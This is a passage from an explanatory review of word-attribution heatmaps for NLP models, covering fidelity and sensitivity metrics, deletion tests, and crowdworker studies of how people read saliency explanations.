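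infidelity = average of (Σ Iᵢ·φᵢ − [F(x) − F(x − I)])²

Here φᵢ is the score of input i per unit of change, so IG's scores must first be divided by the distance from the baseline. A lower result is better. The user chooses which changes to try, and this choice can affect which method ranks best. In the "truly great film" model, the value for "great" is 4 and the output is flat above 1. The gradient for "great" is 0, and IG's score of 2 comes to 0.5 per unit.

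| Change to "great" | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by gradient | Fall predicted by IG | Squared error, gradient | Squared error, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 3.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| From 4 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The gradient accurately predicts the effect of a very small change to the embeddings but is a poor guide to the effect of removing a word. If the user shifts every embedding by a small random amount, infidelity measures how well the scores describe the model's behaviour very close to the text, where there may be no other real text. It approximates a word-deletion test only if each change removes all of a token's embedding dimensions at once.

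Max-sensitivity concerns the explanation alone. It is the largest change in the scores when the input moves by no more than a small radius r:

max-sensitivity = maximum of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

In practice, software tries a number of random shifts and takes the largest result. A low max-sensitivity means the heatmap is stable but not necessarily right, since a program that gave every token a score of 1 would have a max-sensitivity of zero for every model. A correct gradient can also have a high max-sensitivity. If "great" were at 1.01 instead of 4, its gradient would jump from 0 to 2 after a shift of 0.02, and both gradients would be correct.

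*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports that the right amount of smoothing can lower both infidelity and sensitivity. This supports using SmoothGrad if the reader cares about small shifts in the embeddings. But a deletion test removes a word entirely, which can move the input far outside the region that the smoothing covers.

### Deletion in text generators

Newer deletion results mostly lack these corrections. When Nguyen compared IG with random rankings on OLMoE, the random deletions damaged the text too, so the damage alone is unlikely to explain IG's success. But a random ranking is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't show how IG would do against the gradient norm or occlusion on such a model. *Jacobian Scopes* tried two replacements, which rules out a result that depends on one particular replacement, but the altered texts are still just as unfamiliar to the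 models.

For generators such as GPT-2, Madsen and colleagues suggest replacing random tokens with a new mask token during training while still training the model to predict the next word. For models that follow instructions, they mention an option that takes less compute, stating in the prompt that some content may be redacted and marking each gap with "[REDACTED]". They did not test either approach in their experiments.

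## How people read word heatmaps

A heatmap can do well in a deletion test and still mislead readers. Researchers have used three study designs to examine how people read heatmaps, and a good result in one is weak evidence that a heatmap would do well in the others.

| Design | What participants do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with annotators | Mark the words that support the correct answer, without seeing a heatmap | The method picks words that people would pick |
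| Prediction | Guess or change the model's answer, with or without an explanation | The explanation helps people anticipate the model |
| Importance rating | Look at a heatmap and rate how much a word mattered to the model | People's impressions match the scores |

### Words that annotators marked

Atanasova and colleagues included agreement with annotators among their five properties. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked at where such annotations come from. None of the seven datasets in DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark came with both the annotators' qualifications and detailed instructions.

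To see how much these details matter, Chiang and Lee paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark the important words in 100 sentences from SST2 and 100 commonsense questions, with the correct answer shown. They first hired workers whose previous clients had approved more than 80 per cent of their work. These workers marked no words in about 17 per cent of their annotations of the questions, although the instructions said that such work would be rejected. Stricter requirements helped, but some workers with the platform's highest qualification still produced consistently poor annotations. Chiang and Lee therefore picked the workers for their other experiments by hand.

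They then tried seven versions of the instructions. Workers marked 21 per cent of the words in the SST2 sentences when asked for words whose removal would lower their confidence in the sentiment, and 45 per cent when shown examples with whole phrases marked. The table compares three sets of annotations with heatmaps of a BERT classifier, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

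| Method | Mark words that support the sentiment | Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | Follow examples with whole phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| SmoothGrad norm | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients (IG), norm | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Occlusion | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients (IG) ranked first with one set of instructions and third with the others, although the model and heatmaps were the same. All the figures somewhat overstate agreement, because for each sentence Chiang and Lee used whichever of three annotators agreed most with the method.

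A method that agrees closely with human annotators highlights roughly the words that people mark under a particular instruction, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, this does not show that the model used those words. A program that coloured every word in a dictionary of sentiment terms would probably agree well with annotators on film reviews, yet it would draw the same heatmap for every classifier, including one that uses only the star rating.

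### Guessing the class from a few words

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, tested whether people could classify a text from its highest-ranked words alone. They trained BERT on IMDB reviews and on AG News, a set of news texts in four classes, and chose 100 correctly classified texts from each. Workers saw the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words in their original order, with dots replacing the rest, and chose a class or "I don't know". Five workers judged each display, which counted as correct if the true class got more votes than any other answer. The study recruited 800 workers, half of them for a follow-up on misclassified texts.

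The overall scores below average the accuracy at all five lengths, with more weight on the lengths that people found harder.

| Method | IMDB, 5 words | IMDB, overall | AG News, 5 words | AG News, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 74 | 82.3 | 79 | 82.0 |
| Vanilla gradient | 75 | 79.5 | 65 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 78.5 | 73 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 66.9 | 56 | 72.8 |
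| DeepLIFT | 52 | 53.5 | 61 | 68.1 |
| Gradient × input | 46 | 52.1 | 61 | 71.5 |
| Random words | 25 | 42.9 | 46 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 30 | 39.0 | 33 | 62.9 |

IG had the highest overall score on both datasets, but its lead of 2.8 points over the vanilla gradient on IMDB is small for a sample of 100 reviews. Gradient × input, DeepLIFT and LIME were not significantly better than random words. Lu and colleagues suggest that these methods did poorly because they score embeddings instead of words, but that can't be the whole reason, since the vanilla gradient and IG also score embeddings. For gradient × input, a more likely cause is that the signs of its scores are unreliable, as other tests on BERT suggest, which would put decisive words at the bottom of a signed ranking. DeepLIFT shared 87 per cent of its top 40 words with gradient × input, so it would fail on the same texts. The study used Captum's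 default settings throughout, and LIME might have done better with more samples.

LIME came last even though it had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency in earlier deletion tests of BERT on IMDB. Lu and colleagues conclude that a method can do well in automated tests and badly with people. The two kinds of test also measure different things. In Lu's test, a method scores well when its words reveal the class to a person, so if BERT relied on words that mean little to people, a faithful list of those words would score badly. The workers learned nothing about BERT, and their guesses matched its answers only because the researchers had chosen texts that it classified correctly.

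For the texts that the model misclassified, the researchers still counted only the true class as correct. Workers shown IG's top five words identified the true class for 50 of the 100 AG News texts, compared with at most 29 for any other method. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength of IG, which may bring out words that the model could have learned from. But a developer who wants to know why the model was wrong needs words that point to the wrong class it chose, and those would count as a failure in this test.

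Showing more words sometimes made people less accurate. Lu and colleagues call it a "Flip" when workers recognise the class from a shorter list but not from a longer one. Workers recognised one review as negative from IG's top 5 and top 10 words, which included "problem" and "ruins", but not from its top 20, 30 or 40, probably because words such as "well" misled them. On IMDB, at least one Flip occurred for 28 of the 100 reviews with IG, 42 with random words and 54 with gradient × input. Lu and colleagues contrast this with pictures, where people who recognise a cat from a few pixels almost never stop recognising it when they see more. Some Flips may be noise, because a different group of only five workers judged each length, but colouring more words still doesn't necessarily make a heatmap more informative.

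### Predicting what the model will do

In a stricter design, people predict a model's output first without an explanation and then with one. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) traces this design to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) and Hase and Bansal (2020).

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a task that is harder to do by common sense. Crowdworkers studied classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They then predicted the classifiers' answers on new reviews and edited reviews to make a classifier less confident. With a linear model, people who had seen the weight of each word lowered its confidence more than people who had seen no explanations. With BERT, popular explanations of individual reviews gave no such advantage, but word weights from a linear model that the researchers had trained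 to imitate BERT did help. People could therefore learn something useful about BERT from word scores, but the scores had to describe its general behavior, which is hard to work out from one heatmap at a time.

Some recent studies use a language model instead of human readers, which is cheaper. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5-mini predict how three open models would answer a second question about a passage, given their answer to the first. Telling it which sentence had mattered most to the first answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. The share changed by between −1.1 and 0.6 points when it was told which token had mattered most. The scores came from MExGen, a perturbation tool, and GPT-5-mini read them as sentences instead of colours, so this is only indirect evidence about heatmaps. *Limitations of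 Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make such predictions without using the explanations, which makes them doubtful substitutes for human readers.

### How important a coloured word seems

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap fails if people misread its colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English reviews with words in shades of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each review had been to the model. The shades were random, so any consistent difference in ratings between long and short words, for example, had to come from the readers. A statistical model then separated the effect of each feature, such as word length, from the others and from some people's habit of giving high ratings.

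The colour had by far the strongest effect, so people did read the heatmap. But several other features shifted their ratings too:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. A longer word also has a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings, whatever their colour.
- The same shade got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker.
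- Ratings crept up over the course of the experiment.

Participants' comments support some of these findings. One participant gave a full stop highlighted in red only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and real IG scores for a sentiment classifier. Besides the colour, only word length had a significant effect in all three studies. Sentence length and progress through the experiment had an effect in both studies with random colours, but not in the study with IG scores.

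The study with IG also compared two remedies. The first made words lighter if the statistical model predicted that people would overrate them and darker if it predicted that people would underrate them. This removed the drift in ratings over the experiment but replaced the word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting. The adjusted colours also no longer show the method's own scores. The second remedy was a bar chart that gave every word the same space, which eliminated the word-length effect but not the drift. Neither remedy helped with most of the other features. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to stop people from judging words relative to one another, but people still did.

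The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) collected ratings from 100 people on Wikipedia sentences and again found an effect of word length. With random colours, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With real SHAP scores, it was the word to the right that had an effect within a phrase, so the details probably depend on the setting. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score single words at all.

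### A heatmap with a written explanation

The closest recent study of the libraries' methods is a small one, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026). Eidt and Feldhus built a website that explains the output of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it with 18 computer science students. One page shows vanilla gradient, IG or occlusion scores in a grid of input and output tokens, and a second model describes the grid in words. The students gave the grid a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study, and said in interviews that heatmaps were confusing. Yet even the novices answered 95 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly across the site's three pages. The study had no group without the written explanations, so it can't show how much they helped.

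The written explanations also add a new risk, because they can give untested reasons for a score. Eidt and Feldhus checked 204 of the explanations' claims about the three methods' scores and could verify 181. That check compares the text with the scores, and can't show whether the scores reflect what OLMo-2 did. In one example, the explanation attributes a high score for "The" to the word setting a formal tone. The claim passed the check because the score was high enough, although nobody had tested whether tone played any part.

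### Odd heatmaps and odd models

An odd heatmap may come from a poor method, or it may faithfully reflect an odd model. For example, highlighting the surname "Kolstad" in Poerner and colleagues' newsgroup posts was probably faithful. A sensible heatmap is just as ambiguous. Zafar and colleagues found that the vanilla gradient can highlight many of the same words even when a classifier's final layers have random weights.

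Wallace and colleagues' examples for AllenNLP Interpret are useful because they are odd. One sentiment model made an error because of the phrase "tony hawk style", which no annotator would mark as praise. Another model labelled a phrase as a location because of the words "in downtown". This second example came from input reduction, so it shows directly that those words were enough for the label in that sentence. To find out whether "tony hawk style" causes errors more generally, a developer could add it to a hundred negative reviews and count how many the model then classifies as positive.

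Readers may well dismiss this kind of clue. A participant in Schuff and colleagues' study marked down a red full stop because it made no sense, and when explanations disagreed, people in Krishna and colleagues' study often chose the one that fitted their intuition. A developer who reads heatmaps this way will tend to overlook the highlights that could reveal a fault in the model.
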